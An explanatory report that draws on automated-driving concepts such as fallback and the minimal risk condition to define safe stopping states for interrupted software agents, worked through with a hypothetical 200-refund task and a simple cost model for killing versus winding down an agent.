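# Safe stopping states for software agents: what the minimal risk condition of automated driving means for software

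## Fallback and the minimal risk condition, in cars and in software agents

In automated driving, a minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state to which a person or a driving system brings a vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. A typical example is a car stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. Fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. A person or the system must then either take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Engineers and regulators use the two concepts to decide in advance who must act when an automated vehicle can no longer drive itself, and what state the vehicle should end up in.

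A software agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the actions the model requests. Such agents can issue payments, change records and send messages, and they can fail halfway through a task much as a car can fail halfway through a trip. A safe stopping state, the software counterpart of the minimal risk condition, would be one in which people can leave an interrupted task until someone takes it over.

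### The driving task and its limits

The driving vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a system that can drive wherever a typically skilled person could). SAE is an association of engineers, and J3016 defines terms without imposing requirements. Manufacturers assign the levels themselves, based on what they intend a feature to do. Each level applies to a single feature, so one car may offer a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and a Level 4 parking feature.

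The "dynamic driving task" is the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel.

Below Level 5, an automated feature does this work only within its "operational design domain", the conditions its makers designed it for. These can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the speed of traffic. One example in J3016 is a feature that works only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather. A brief lapse in the conditions does not always count as leaving the domain. A feature that needs visible lane lines may get past a short stretch where they are worn by using its map or following the car ahead. It has to hand over only when the lines stay obscured for longer.

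### Who performs the fallback

Fallback begins when a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably, or when the vehicle leaves its domain. A person performing the fallback may keep driving, if the vehicle still works, or bring it to a minimal risk condition. A driving system performing the fallback can only do the latter. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, makes much the same distinction, which it takes from a separate ISO vocabulary.

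Up to Level 2, a human driver supervises the whole time, so there is little question of who acts. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within its domain and nobody has to watch the road, but a human must still perform the fallback. SAE International calls this person the fallback-ready user, who must be qualified and able to drive, and receptive to an alert. Being receptive is less demanding than keeping watch. A person can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without listening for it, and Level 3 relies on that kind of attention.

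The alert is called a "request to intervene". A Level 3 system issues one when it detects a failure or nears the edge of its domain, then keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user takes over. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature introduced in 2021, gave drivers 10 seconds, according to EVMagz. (WardsAuto reported that Mercedes has since replaced Drive Pilot with a driver-assistance system in the 2026 S-Class while it develops a faster Level 3 successor.) Some failures need no alert because the user can feel the car handling badly, as when a tyre bursts, and J3016 makes the user responsible for responding whether or not the system has noticed.

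At Level 4 the system performs the fallback, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car in a city centre has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. In another, the main electrical supply fails and the system uses backup power to reach its stop. A Level 4 car may invite its passenger to take the wheel when the freeway ends, but it can stop safely if nobody answers, so the invitation is not a request to intervene. If the passenger wants to drive while the car is in a tight convoy, with gaps too small for a human driver, the system can keep control until it has steered clear of the other vehicles.

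Driving and fallback are distinct functions, and a system that can perform one may not be able to perform the other. A Level 3 system can drive competently for hours and still have no reliable way of getting off the road when something breaks. Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves if there is a clear shoulder beside them, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot do it every time the need arises. A system reaches Level 4 only if people can rely on it to end a trip safely without their help, however smoothly it drives. Similarly, an agent's good record of completing tasks is no evidence of what happens when a task breaks off.

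The fallback can fail too. A Level 3 user may never respond to the request, and a bad enough fault may disable the computer that was supposed to bring a Level 4 car to the roadside. For these cases J3016 has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for a vehicle function that brings the car to a controlled stop in its current path, which may well be a lane of traffic. This function is outside the driving system, which matters because a last-resort stop is of little use if it depends on the component that has failed. SAE International distinguishes it from the Level 4 fallback because it acts only after the driving system has disengaged or can no longer act.

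### What the stopped condition looks like

SAE International allows a minimal risk condition to be a stop in the current path, a move out of the active lanes, or a return to the depot, depending on what has failed and where. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, gives two examples. For a vehicle on a highway with a minor sensor fault, the condition may be a gentle stop on the hard shoulder. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might do best to halt at once.

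The definition of the minimal risk condition has changed slightly over time. In January 2020 BSI described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June 2020 the aim was only to reduce the risk of a crash, and in March 2022 the definition covered the risk of "a collision or other loss". The last change matters for software, where the loss is more often money or data than a collision. Critics of the concept include the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who called it ambiguous in a piece for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022).

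Regulators have nevertheless taken up the idea. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Proposed guidance to those rules, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the expected end state as a full stop with the parking brake applied. It allows the vehicle to reach that state in different ways, depending on the situation and the system's capabilities.

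### The parts of a software agent

An agent is harder to point at than a car. It consists of several pieces of software, often run by different companies.

The model generates text and, on its own, does nothing else. The harness is the program around it. As Joshi (2026) describes it in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, the harness queries the model, performs the actions the reply calls for, reports the results back, and repeats this until the task is finished. Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision", since the harness determines whether anything happens. Engineers often shorten this to "agent = model + harness". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the formula to a series of articles that the software company LangChain published early in 2026.

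Much of what matters when an agent fails is part of its harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components, including the permission rules, the records of what the agent has done, and the machinery for checkpoints, retries and timeouts. The harness also affects how well an agent works. The paper cites a test of 50 mobile-programming tasks in which the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Two agents built on the same model but with different harnesses may therefore behave quite differently when a task is interrupted.

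The platform is the infrastructure and accounts the harness runs on, including whatever issues its credentials (the keys and passwords it uses to log in elsewhere). Outside services are systems the agent acts on but does not control, such as a payment processor or a mail provider. The user is the person who sets the task. How duties in a failure should be divided among these parties is a separate question.

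Text becomes action in a short cycle. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets it out for the company's Claude models, in the common case where the customer's own program runs the tools. For a single refund it would go like this:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the history of the task so far and a list of available tools, one of which issues refunds.
2. The model generates a tool call, a short block of structured text containing the name of the tool, an identifier for this particular call and the inputs: this customer, $40. No money has moved yet.
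3. The harness reads the block, checks it against the permission rules and sends a refund request to the payment processor.
4. The processor makes the refund and sends back a confirmation. The agent has now had an effect, a change outside its own memory.
5. The harness adds the confirmation to the history and sends the whole of it back to the model, which generates the next call.

The identifier lets the harness match each result to the call that produced it. If a tool fails, the harness can return an error message in place of a result and flag it as an error, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes. The model then generates its next step from that message, which is its only information about what happened at the payment processor.

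A single user request can set off hundreds of these calls. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, that the cycle normally ends when the model stops requesting tools and sends the user a message, for instance to say that it has added the requested file. The cycle can also end early if the model reaches a limit on output length or refuses to continue, and Anthropic leaves it to the customer's program to handle such endings. If the harness crashes, the cycle ends without a closing message.

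### Two hundred refunds

Suppose a company asks an agent to refund 200 customers $40 each, $8,000 in total, and the agent stops partway through the list. It was refunding one customer at a time. To do so, it had locked part of the company's database, which keeps other programs from changing the records, and had opened a session with administrator rights. It had also scheduled an email to all 200 customers saying "your refund has been paid".

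| Item | State when the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Refunds 1 to 120 | Confirmed by the payment processor ($4,800) |
| Refund 121 | Call timed out: the harness sent it and received no answer in time ($40) |
| Refunds 122 to 200 | Not started ($3,160) |
| Database lock | Still held |
| Administrator session | Valid for 50 more minutes |
| Emails | 200 scheduled for 17:00 |

If the emails go out as planned, at least 79 customers will read that they have received money that nobody has sent. The same may be true of the 121st customer.

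In the simplest sense, this agent has already stopped, since the model is generating nothing and the harness is making no calls. But it stopped wherever it happened to be, like a car that loses power, without releasing the lock or closing the session, and the emails are still due at five o'clock. A driver in trouble tries to pull over onto the shoulder, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for this agent.

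## Why a stopped vehicle can still be a hazard

A car stopped in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it, and an empty robotaxi stopped in front of a fire station can cause harm by blocking fire engines. On a loose reading of the standards, both vehicles have reached a minimal risk condition. Engineers and lawyers have spent some years working out what a stop must achieve to count as safe. The same problem arises with the refund agent.

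### Expected and attainable conditions

In a critical piece for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith notes that J3016 allows latitude in where a vehicle stops. Taken literally, this makes the minimal risk condition whatever state the system can still reach. A system whose makers gave it only the ability to brake in its lane would then reach its minimal risk condition every time it did so. Level 4 is defined by reaching that condition without human help, so any system that reliably stops, no matter where, would be Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist. That result is odd because typical Level 3 features can already stop by themselves, though not reliably on the shoulder.

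Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The attainable minimal risk condition is the state a vehicle can reach given every constraint it faces, including faults in the driving system. The expected minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, with no allowance for the driving system's own shortcomings. He illustrates the difference with three Level 4 cars:

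| What happens | Attainable condition | Expected condition |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| The car hits a deer and loses critical sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

No driving system could get the first two cars to the shoulder. The third car can still drive there, but its system cannot detect whether the way is clear. Stopping in the lane may well be its best remaining option. Smith does not dispute this, but he wants people to call it a failure. A human driver blinded in the same collision might also stop in the lane, but engineers can equip a car, unlike a person, with spare sensors.

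The expected condition is a minimum standard. A vehicle should stop outside the active lanes unless its mechanical state or the surroundings prevent it. The standard is the same for cars with poor backup power as for cars with good backup power, although those with poor backup power will fail to meet it more often. It is also the same at Levels 3 and 4, which restores the distinction between them, since the developer promises that the system will meet the standard at Level 4 but not at Level 3.

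Smith's scheme needs a boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which he concedes is hard to draw. For example, it is unclear whether a brake actuator belongs to the driving system, especially in a vehicle designed for automation from the start. The same problem arises with software agents. If the refund agent's harness has no command for withdrawing scheduled emails, leaving them in the queue is the best state the agent can attain. If the mail provider offers cancellation but nobody connected it to the harness, Smith's test would count that state as a failure of the agent. If the provider doesn't offer cancellation, the limit is more like the blizzard, a condition outside the agent.

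### Safe states

Even a stop that meets Smith's expectation can be dangerous, as the car with the broken driveshaft shows. Vehicle engineers have a separate term, "safe state", which Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) define in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* as a state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. This definition assumes a threshold above which people will not accept the risk. The minimal risk condition has no such threshold. It is the state the vehicle reaches once its safety mechanisms have acted, and the remaining risk may still be too high. When Stolte and colleagues reviewed the standards, a draft of ISO 21448 equated the two terms, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 kept them apart.

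Whether a state is safe also depends on what surrounds the system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car steered by two electric motors. If one develops a fault, it stops applying force. That is safe if the other motor is strong enough to steer the car alone, which nobody can tell by examining the failed motor. Similarly, the safety of a car stopped at the roadside depends on other drivers steering round it.

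ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, which leaves out damage to property and reputation. A software version would need a broader definition, since an agent could get all 200 refunds wrong without injuring anyone.

German law uses a third term, the "risk-minimised state". *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* quotes the law as requiring the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place and turn on its hazard lights, to keep occupants, other road users and third parties as safe as possible. But "safest possible" is still relative, so a vehicle could meet this requirement by stopping somewhere unsafe if every other available place was worse.

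### Grades of stopping manoeuvre

The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that takes a vehicle from the failure to the stop. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), part 1 of ISO 23793, requires the manoeuvre to stop the car in the safest achievable way, which is often not the quickest. The system should keep looking for ways to lower the risk as the car slows down, and it may break traffic rules to do so. It should begin the manoeuvre only when it cannot carry on driving, and after that it cannot return to normal operation automatically.

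BSI's *ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems*, an earlier proposal for the standard, listed five types of stop:

1. braking without any steering
2. stopping within the current lane, with steering
3. stopping in an adjacent lane
4. stopping on the shoulder
5. stopping in a parking lane

The published edition divides stops more simply, into those in a traffic lane and those on the shoulder. It sets requirements and tests only for the two simplest types, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. ISO registered a second part, on shoulder stops, as a new project in August 2024. The first part therefore covers only stops that leave the car in traffic, which Smith would accept only when nothing better is physically possible.

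Smith once suggested a longer scale, running from a stop on the spot to a stop outside a hospital emergency department. The industry has since moved towards finer distinctions. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) offers a taxonomy of stopped conditions for driverless vehicles.

Sometimes the best option is for a vehicle to stop where it is. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) considers a vehicle that loses its main power and then its backup. Stopping in its path is better than letting it roll until its momentum runs out, because it might hit something on the way. But braking without accounting for the surroundings can also be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues,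 2026) describes an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers. In it, a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how fast the following driver reacted, and under their assumptions they judged the strategy unsafe. In their view, a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings is not a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well.

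### Robotaxis that stopped in the wrong place

Robotaxis have made many bad stops in public. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) compiles eleven entries from news reports, city documents and a legislative hearing, and sorts them by whether the weakness was in perception, planning, control or some combination. In one entry from 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In another, several cars in Austin pulled over during severe weather, as their designers intended, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

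The collection shows how a stop can cause harm, but it is weak evidence of how often it does. Five of the eleven entries come from a single hearing in the California legislature, and one concerns a delivery robot. At least three are not really about stopping: a car driving at night without headlights, cars that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires, and a car that drove away from police during a vehicle stop. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently.

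The most serious case took place in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and a robotaxi run by the company Cruise then struck her too. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her underneath it as it tried to pull over to the roadside. The roadside is usually a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but here the attempt to reach it caused some of the injury. Tandon and colleagues leave out this attempt and attribute the extra harm to a sudden stop. Cruise later recalled the software, which could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed put.

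During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis stopped in place and human drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo said that cars at darkened traffic lights had sent its remote staff a surge of requests for confirmation, and that the backlog had delayed some replies. One stationary car is usually a nuisance, but when a single cause halts much of a fleet, the cars block one another's way out and wait for the same few human helpers.

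In March 2026, according to Tandon and colleagues, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the car away by hand. On 8 July the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to the developers of driverless systems, and its announcement described "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes the letter as calling the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency". Engineers use that phrase for a system that lacks an ability it needs, rather than one that has broken down. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) pointed out that the same administration was loosening federal rules to speed up deployment.

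How long a vehicle stays stopped matters as well as where it stops. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who said she waited 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at an intersection before calling the police. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that California will penalise companies whose vehicles are in the way for more than 30 minutes.

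Stopping in a minimal risk condition still prevents crashes. Tandon and colleagues agree that it reduces the immediate risk of a collision, and none of their cases suggests that a car with failed sensors should keep driving. But crash statistics cannot show whether the stops are good enough. Injury crashes per mile, the usual measure of robotaxi safety, covers all of a fleet's driving. An ambulance stuck behind a stationary car does not count as a crash, so a company could have an excellent injury record and still have a serious problem with where its cars stop.

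### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Someone eventually has to move a stopped car. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, found that regulations cover how to reach a minimal risk condition in some detail but contain very little on how to leave one. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave only after its self-checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The rules don't cover what to do if the cause remains, or if the car has partly recovered but lost, say, its backup power supply.

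What a stopped car can do next depends largely on why it stopped. A car that stopped for heavy rain may be able to continue when the rain eases, but one with a broken sensor cannot. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 causes and group them into failures during normal operation, cases where the car reaches the limits of its design domain, and events the designers did not foresee or allow for.

Once the car has stopped, a remote operator can send it back into traffic, leave it where it is, or have it "limp" to a better spot. If it has broken down in a motorway lane, moving it to the shoulder carries its own risks. The connection may drop halfway, the faulty car may swerve into a faster lane, or drivers who have grown used to a stationary obstacle may be surprised when it moves. A car on the shoulder is safer, but changing traffic can make that position unsafe too, and merging back into fast traffic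 may be riskier than staying, even when the car is working again. Kröger and Brettin warn that the operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks. The operator also relies mainly on the car's own sensors for information, and those may be what failed.

They based their analysis on branching diagrams of yes-or-no questions, which they drew up for five of the causes in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. The risk levels are illustrative. The analysis is useful for identifying the decisions an operator faces, but it does not measure how often each choice goes wrong.

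Countries handle a stopped car differently. In Germany, the operator reviews manoeuvres that the car proposes. In Switzerland, only a driver on site may move the car if the system cannot leave the minimal risk condition by itself. In the United States, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance because companies' policies and staff qualifications vary widely.

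Kröger and Brettin suggest dealing with part of the problem before the trip begins, by keeping the vehicle off any stretch of road where a stop would be unacceptable, even if it can handle the driving there. Brettin and colleagues apply the same idea to remote operation, using the example of an automated car that reaches a construction site it cannot handle and calls a remote driver to guide it through. If the connection fails halfway, the remote driver loses control and the automated system is outside the conditions it was designed for, so neither can bring the car to a proper stop. Nobody can guarantee the connection, so Brettin and colleagues would allow remote driving only where a dedicated system on board could make an acceptable stop without it. Under a comparable rule, the refund agent would not be allowed to start on the 200 customers unless its harness could leave the job in an acceptable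 state after any one of them.

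## What a safe stopping state in software would have to satisfy

A parked car is close to neutral because its engine is off and it will do nothing further until someone comes for it. A software agent may not have a comparable state, because most of what it changes belongs to other systems and stays changed after the agent stops. Three views are plausible. The first is that agents have no neutral state. The second is that only agents that have changed nothing outside a private workspace have one. The third is that engineers can create one in advance by holding back an agent's effects until the whole task is approved.

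### The case against a neutral state

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares stopping an agent with older stopping problems. Stopping an escalator is generally safe, but operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order because the running process keeps heat and pressure in check. Halting one part of an agent may leave other parts running, and the effects the agent has already produced elsewhere persist, as do its scheduled tasks and the instructions it has already sent. A clean stop has to close each of these in turn.

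Often nobody can undo what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a payment or a message may have no literal undo because the agent doesn't own the system it changed. Of the 435 works it surveys on agents with lasting memory, only 27 offer any way of rolling back. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system in which several agents work on the same data and each tool, before it acts, saves whatever a reversal would need. For example, a tool that deletes a database copies it first. But the paper lists sending external mail and making a payment as operations with no reverse "at any cost".

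Stopping therefore cannot restore the world to its state before the task. The minimal risk condition doesn't require that, because it concerns only the risk from the stop onward. A car on the hard shoulder may have dented another car on its way there and still meet the condition. In the refund example, the first 120 payments are permanent, but they are correct, so leaving them alone does no harm. The problems are the unfinished work and the unsent emails, and people can address both.

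Software engineers also defined a kind of neutral state long before language-model agents existed. Kramer and Magee proposed that a component of a running system should become "quiescent" before engineers replace it, so that the replacement doesn't break the rest of the system. Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues explain in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency* why being idle is not enough. In their example, a login component issues a security token and is then idle until another component asks it to verify the token. If engineers install a version with different encryption during that gap, the verification fails. For the login component to be quiescent, every transaction begun by components that depend on it must have finished, and those components must not start new ones until the update is over.

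The refund agent is idle in the same inadequate sense between any two tool calls. Quiescence would be a better target, but Baresi and colleagues warn that reaching it can be highly disruptive because so much else has to wait. Their model also assumes that every transaction finishes within a bounded time, but a task that depends on a customer answering an email may have no time limit. Even a bounded delay, which a planned update can be scheduled around, may be too long for a failing agent.

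### Read-only and private work

Stopping safely is much easier for some agents. If an agent only reads documents and drafts a summary, people can stop it at any point and lose nothing but the summary. It may still hold a lock or an open session, which someone then has to release or close.

If an agent makes all its changes in a private copy, its owner can abandon the task and discard the copy at any time before the agent takes an action that nothing can undo. The distinctions behind this go back to *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), a paper on databases. Gray called an action "unprotected" if nobody needs to undo it, such as writing a temporary file. Ordinary database changes are "protected", which means the system can undo them and must do so if it abandons the task. Dispensing cash is a "real" action, which nothing can undo.

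Common tools can fail to discard all of an agent's changes. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares its own rollback mechanism with the commands of Git, the version-control program most programmers use. In each trial, an agent took a bad step, the system rolled it back, and a check established whether work could resume. Two of the usual Git commands left a median of 73 differences from the original state, partly because Git ignores files that nobody has told it to track, and work could resume in none of the 15 trials. With a clean-up command added, work could resume in 12 trials, and the other three failed because Git did not restore the files' permissions. Cordon's mechanism left no differences and allowed work to resume in all 15 trials, with a median rollback time of about four milliseconds.

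### Holding effects back until the whole task is approved

The refund agent's job consists of real actions, so a private copy is not enough. Gray's answer was to defer such actions. The system keeps a log of the payouts it owes and makes them only when the transaction "commits", or becomes final. Each entry has a number so that the system can discard duplicates if it has to work through the log again after a crash.

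Cordon, a research prototype, applies this approach to language-model agents. It sits between the agent and its tools and treats the whole task as a single transaction:

1. Prepare. Cordon intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. It makes changes to local files in "shadow state", a private view that the agent can read but the outside world cannot. It puts outward-facing actions, such as messages and payments, in an "effect outbox". Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results it draws on, its authorisation and an idempotency key, which lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
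2. Validate. Cordon checks the staged changes and effects together against the user's current intent, the authority the agent has and the system's policies. It can hold an action until a human approves it.
3. Commit or abort. If the check succeeds, Cordon writes a manifest of everything it is about to do, makes the local changes permanent and releases the approved effects. If the check fails, it discards the changes and cancels the effects.

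Cordon's recovery from a crash depends on how far the transaction had got. If no command had run, Cordon can abort automatically. If some commands had run, a person must review the task, because Cordon cannot determine how far they got. If the crash came during validation, Cordon validates again. If it came just before the commit, Cordon compares the manifest with the staged files and either finishes the commit or rolls it back. It doesn't resend an effect it has already dispatched unless it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

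Under this scheme, the refund agent would have stopped with 120 refunds in the outbox and no money moved. The company could throw the list away or have another agent complete it, and the only harm to customers would be the delay.

Chen and colleagues designed Cordon mainly for security. An agent that reads a log, summarises it and messages a colleague may leak a password from the log, although each step looks harmless by itself. They tested Cordon on 45 such workflows. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred every time. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 beforehand and detected another 5 too late. Cordon stopped all 45. Approving every request raised average task time from about 26 to 31 seconds. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

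The perfect score is good evidence that staging holds effects back, but the researchers built the workflows themselves and used them to test for harmful actions rather than crashes. The rollback trials are closer to the problem of a failing agent, though they covered only five scenarios. Deliberately undoing a bad step is also easier than recovering from a crash while the outbox is emptying.

A staged task is most vulnerable during its release. Cordon cannot release 200 refunds at once, so it sends them to the payment processor one by one. A crash after the 120th would leave the company with much the same half-finished job as before, though with a better record of it. Staging shortens the risky period from the whole task to the release.

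Some tasks cannot hold all their actions for a final release. Gray's example was a travel agent who deals separately with an airline, a car-hire firm and a hotel. Each company treats its booking as complete, so the travel agent can't hold all three open until the customer decides. If the trip falls through, the travel agent has to use compensation, such as cancelling the reservation. Where that is impossible, Gray's last resort was a message to a human: "Help, I can't handle this". A software agent has a similar problem whenever it needs a real booking reference or payment confirmation to continue, because an outbox cannot supply one.

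Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only actions that go through Cordon and have effects it can observe. If a plugin or an outside service gives Cordon no way to stage an action, Cordon either blocks the action or records that the action has crossed the boundary. *CoAgent* instead delays irreversible tools, refusing a payment until every agent ahead in the running order has committed its work. This prevents conflicts between agents but doesn't help an agent that fails just after paying.

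Some tasks therefore have a neutral state, and staging provides one for more tasks. For the rest, people can ask only for a state good enough to leave the task in until someone takes over.

### A working test

The law offers little help with what counts as good enough. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what that means. The working test below is this report's own. An interrupted task is in a safe stopping state if all of the following are true:

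1. No new effect can start.
2. Every effect the agent began is either known or marked as unknown.
3. Nothing will fire later without an owner.
4. The agent holds nothing that others need.
5. A named party knows about the stop.

The first condition is stricter than it looks, because an agent that appears to have stopped may still be acting. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) counts an effect as having happened once the tool can no longer recall it, such as when it hands over an email for delivery. By that definition, none of the six agent frameworks (toolkits for building harnesses) he tested fully did what their stop and approval controls imply. Joshi similarly found a harness that reported a command as aborted while the command kept running and finished.

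The second condition is met if the records mark the status of refund 121 as unknown, even if nobody has established whether it was paid. If they list it as unpaid, the next person may pay it twice. If they list it as paid, the customer may never get the money.

The third condition allows scheduled actions to stay in place only if someone has accepted responsibility for them. They need an owner because, as Ding and colleagues point out, an action that someone authorised last week may no longer be permitted when it runs.

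For the fourth condition, Gray recommended that long transactions release their locks while dormant. Other programs can then see half-finished work, so the records need to show which refunds are incomplete. The fifth condition is the equivalent of a stopped car calling for help, so a message to a shared inbox that nobody checks would not satisfy it.

The refund agent fails on every point:

| Condition | When the agent stops | What would satisfy it |
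|---|---|---|
| No new effect can start | The administrator session works for 50 more minutes | Close the session and block further refunds |
| Begun effects are known or marked unknown | Refund 121 has no result and no label | Mark it as unknown |
| Nothing fires without an owner | 200 emails are due at 17:00 | Withdraw them, or have someone take charge of them |
| Nothing others need is held | The database lock is in place | Release the lock |
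| A named party knows | Nobody has heard about the stop | Alert a particular person and get a reply |

None of the remedies involves paying the remaining 79 customers. The task is unfinished but can wait, like the journey of a car stopped on the hard shoulder. The test also does not assess the quality of the agent's work, so an agent that had sent all 200 refunds to the wrong accounts could still pass.

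### The cost of stopping and the cost of waiting

Meeting all five conditions takes time, and a failing agent may not have much. The alternative is to kill it at once and leave everything as it is. Machinery engineers have a similar choice, and the standard that Perez cites distinguishes a "category 0" stop, which cuts the power immediately, from a "category 1" stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.

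One way to compare the options is to choose the stopping state with the lowest value of C + hT. Here C is the cost of reaching the state, h is the harm it causes per hour, and T is the number of hours until someone takes over. Suppose that killing the refund agent costs nothing, but that the lock and the open session then cause $60 of harm an hour. A short wind-down costs $5 and reduces the harm to $2 an hour. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice depends on the wait:

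| Time until takeover | Kill at once | Wind down first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $2.00 | $5.07 |
| 1 hour | $60 | $7 |
| 12 hours | $720 | $29 |

The two options cost the same when 60T = 5 + 2T, which gives T = 5/58 of an hour, or just over five minutes. The wind-down is cheaper for any wait longer than that, while killing the agent is cheaper if an engineer is already at the keyboard.

Usually nobody knows the wait in advance. Since the cost rises in proportion to T, the choice depends on the average wait, and a few long waits can make up most of that average. Suppose that nine failures in ten get a response within a minute, while the tenth happens on a Friday evening and goes unnoticed for 60 hours. The average wait is then about six hours, and the wind-down is clearly better on average even though it is the worse choice nine times out of ten. A wind-down can be worthwhile even if it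 is unreliable. If it failed one time in five and left the harm at $60 an hour, the break-even wait would rise only from about five minutes to six and a half.

The rate of harm is rarely constant in practice. The open session stops being a danger when it expires, whereas the emails cause no harm until 17:00 and then a lot at once. A more careful calculation would add up the harm over the whole wait instead of multiplying by a single rate. Some harms are also hard to quantify. Even the least harmful state available may carry more risk than anyone should accept. This is the distinction Stolte and colleagues drew between a minimal risk condition and a safe state.

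The answer changes if the agent is doing damage. Suppose it is sending ten $40 refunds a minute to the wrong people and continues during a two-minute wind-down. That adds $800 to the cost of winding down, so killing the agent is cheaper unless the wait is nearly 14 hours or longer.

Blocking new effects first and winding down afterwards often avoids this choice. Once the harness refuses all further refunds, the damage ends, and a separate program can release the lock and withdraw the emails without hurrying. This works only if the block doesn't depend on the faulty agent's cooperation. Perez argues that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass. If the fault is in the harness itself, the block has to come from the platform or the payment processor.

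### Expected and attainable states for agents

Choosing the lowest value of C + hT selects the best state an agent can reach. A harness that can only kill the process would therefore always reach its "best" state, which is the circularity Bryant Walker Smith found in the definition of the minimal risk condition. His remedy, from his piece for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, works here too. An agent's expected stopping state is the best one a competently built harness could reach, given the outside services it has to deal with, and its attainable state is the best one its actual harness can reach.

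Harnesses differ in their stop controls. According to *Airlock* (2026), which compares these controls across several agent frameworks, CrewAI has no command for stopping or cancelling a run, only limits on time and steps. OpenAI's Agents SDK can cancel a streamed run immediately or at the end of the turn. Developers who build on CrewAI may be able to do no better than kill the process. This lowers the state they can attain but not the one expected of them, since they could have added the missing control or picked another framework. Khan's tests also suggest that better design is feasible. One framework rejects a time limit on a tool it cannot cancel, while others report a timeout but still let the tool's action take effect.

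Other limits are outside the harness. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancel request "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Even a well-built harness cannot force an outside service to stop, so the expected state has to allow for work that continues after a cancel request.

The gap between the two states also costs money. Suppose the refund agent has no wind-down and nobody takes over for three hours. On the invented numbers, killing it costs $180, whereas a better harness would have kept the cost to $11. The harness accounts for the other $169, even if killing the agent was the right decision at the time.

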